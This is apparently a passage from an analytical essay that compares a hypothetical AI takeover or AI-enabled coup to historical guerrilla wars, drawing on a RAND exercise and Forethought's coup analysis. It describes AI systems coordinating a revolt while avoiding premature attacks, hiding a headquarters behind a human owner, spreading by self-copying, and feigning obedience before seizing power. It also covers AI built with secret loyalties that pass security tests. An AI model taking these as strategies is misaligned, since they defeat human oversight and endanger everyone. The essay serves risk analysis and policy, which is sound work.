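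The factories would therefore be a better target than the robots. Only a few plants make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines and materials from many countries. Power lines and cooling systems are also hard to hide. While people still ran part of this supply chain, they could do more damage by stopping work than by ambushing patrols.

An AI ruler would presumably know this and guard the supply chain heavily or take it over. The robotics companies in Critch and Tsimerman's story already have robots that mine and manufacture everything needed to make more robots. If that happened, insurgents would have to fight their way into the factories.

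People also need electricity at least as much as the machines do. Haiti's rebels could burn Cap Français and retreat to the mountains. Most people in a modern city would have no such refuge, and destroying the power supply would disrupt their water, hospitals and food deliveries. The AI ruler might keep its own generators running longer than the people could hold out. Sabotage would work best where insurgents could cut power to the data centres and factories without cutting it to everyone else.

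### Sanctuary and outside patrons

If AI forces controlled only one country, its insurgents could have a friendly border and a neighbour with heavy weapons, as the Viet Minh did. Lyall and Wilson found that outside support for insurgents reduced a state's chance of winning more than any other factor they tested. Other governments would have a reason to provide that support, since AI forces might occupy them next.

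That help, including howitzers, would disappear if AI forces controlled the whole world. Forethought warns that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually let the coup's leaders dominate everyone else. Insurgents might still survive for a long time, but they would have to rely on forests, tunnels and other places with few sensors.

The most useful patron might be another AI system, which could match the ruler's speed and skill. Haiti's rebels benefited similarly from the rivalry between Britain and France. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AI systems would protect people. He argues that if the systems' goals differ from ours and they work together, the outcome depends on AI's total strength relative to humanity's. But he assumes that they would cooperate. AI systems with conflicting goals might have as much reason to fight each other as European empires did.

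Relying on such a patron would be dangerous, because an AI patron strong enough to defeat the current ruler would probably be strong enough to take its place. The Filipinos had American help against Spain in 1898 and then came under American rule. The Mexican peoples who fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs came under Spanish rule.

### When the AI is the insurgent

While AI systems were still trying to take power, they might have many of a guerrilla's advantages. Karnofsky compares them to a population preparing to revolt, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it can act together. Their sanctuary would be what he calls an AI headquarters. The authorities would struggle to recognize it because it might legally belong to a human ally.

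*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about this stage of a conflict. In four two-hour sessions, current and former officials and policy analysts played senior members of the American government. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

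The players faced something close to the identification problem. At first they could not tell whether China, terrorists or an AI system had attacked them. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war, but if it was an AI system, they needed China's help at once. They also wanted to shut down only the infected machines, but they did not know which ones were infected. Like occupiers facing guerrillas, they lacked the information to respond selectively, and an indiscriminate response would have badly damaged their own country.

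In two of the sessions, players disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment the government needed.

The exercise covers only the first week of a crisis, and its designers made the agents widespread from the start, so it provides little evidence about how likely such an attack is or how AI would govern afterwards. But it suggests that governments could begin the conflict less well informed than their opponents. Governments usually beat insurgents at home, which is somewhat reassuring, but AI agents could replace their losses by copying themselves, which human guerrillas cannot do.

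### A few people ruling through AI

A small group that used AI to seize power would have weaknesses that an AI system acting for itself might lack. Most entries in the table are inferences from how human rulers have behaved.

| Condition | AI acting for itself | A few people ruling through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Robots are replaceable, though the system may resist deletion | The rulers fear for themselves and their families |
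| A home to withdraw to | Perhaps servers elsewhere | Exile, or their own country if they rule a foreign one |
| Divisions at the top | Only if AI systems have conflicting goals | Likely, especially when a ruler dies |
| Moral restraint | Depends on what the system learned in training | Depends on the rulers and on which orders their AI will refuse |
| Disease and old age | No effect | The rulers die, though their AI may go on carrying out their wishes |

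If the rulers governed a foreign country but still had to win elections at home, much of the old pattern of guerrilla success could return. Few of their own people would die, but voters might still object to the expense or to what the robots were doing.

Forethought is most worried about rulers who don't need anyone's support. It describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build AI with a secret loyalty that passed every security test. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, design weapons or break into other forces' computers. After the coup, the rulers could replace even the allies who had helped them, and might stay in power indefinitely.

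A ruler whose army consisted of loyal machines would not face the kind of check that Portugal's junior officers provided when they turned against its colonial wars.

If two rulers shared control, each would still have reason to fear that the other had secretly secured the robots' loyalty. Insurgents could offer one of them a deal, as Haitian leaders repeatedly did with rival empires. The rulers might also misjudge their AI. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed for a time with systems that only seemed obedient and later took power themselves.

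AI soldiers could also refuse illegal orders more reliably than human ones, if their makers built them to. Forethought expects public pressure for this but worries about haste and ambiguity. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that nobody control enough of it to stage a coup. These rules would have to be in place before a coup, because anyone trying to restore them afterwards would have to confront the AI forces.
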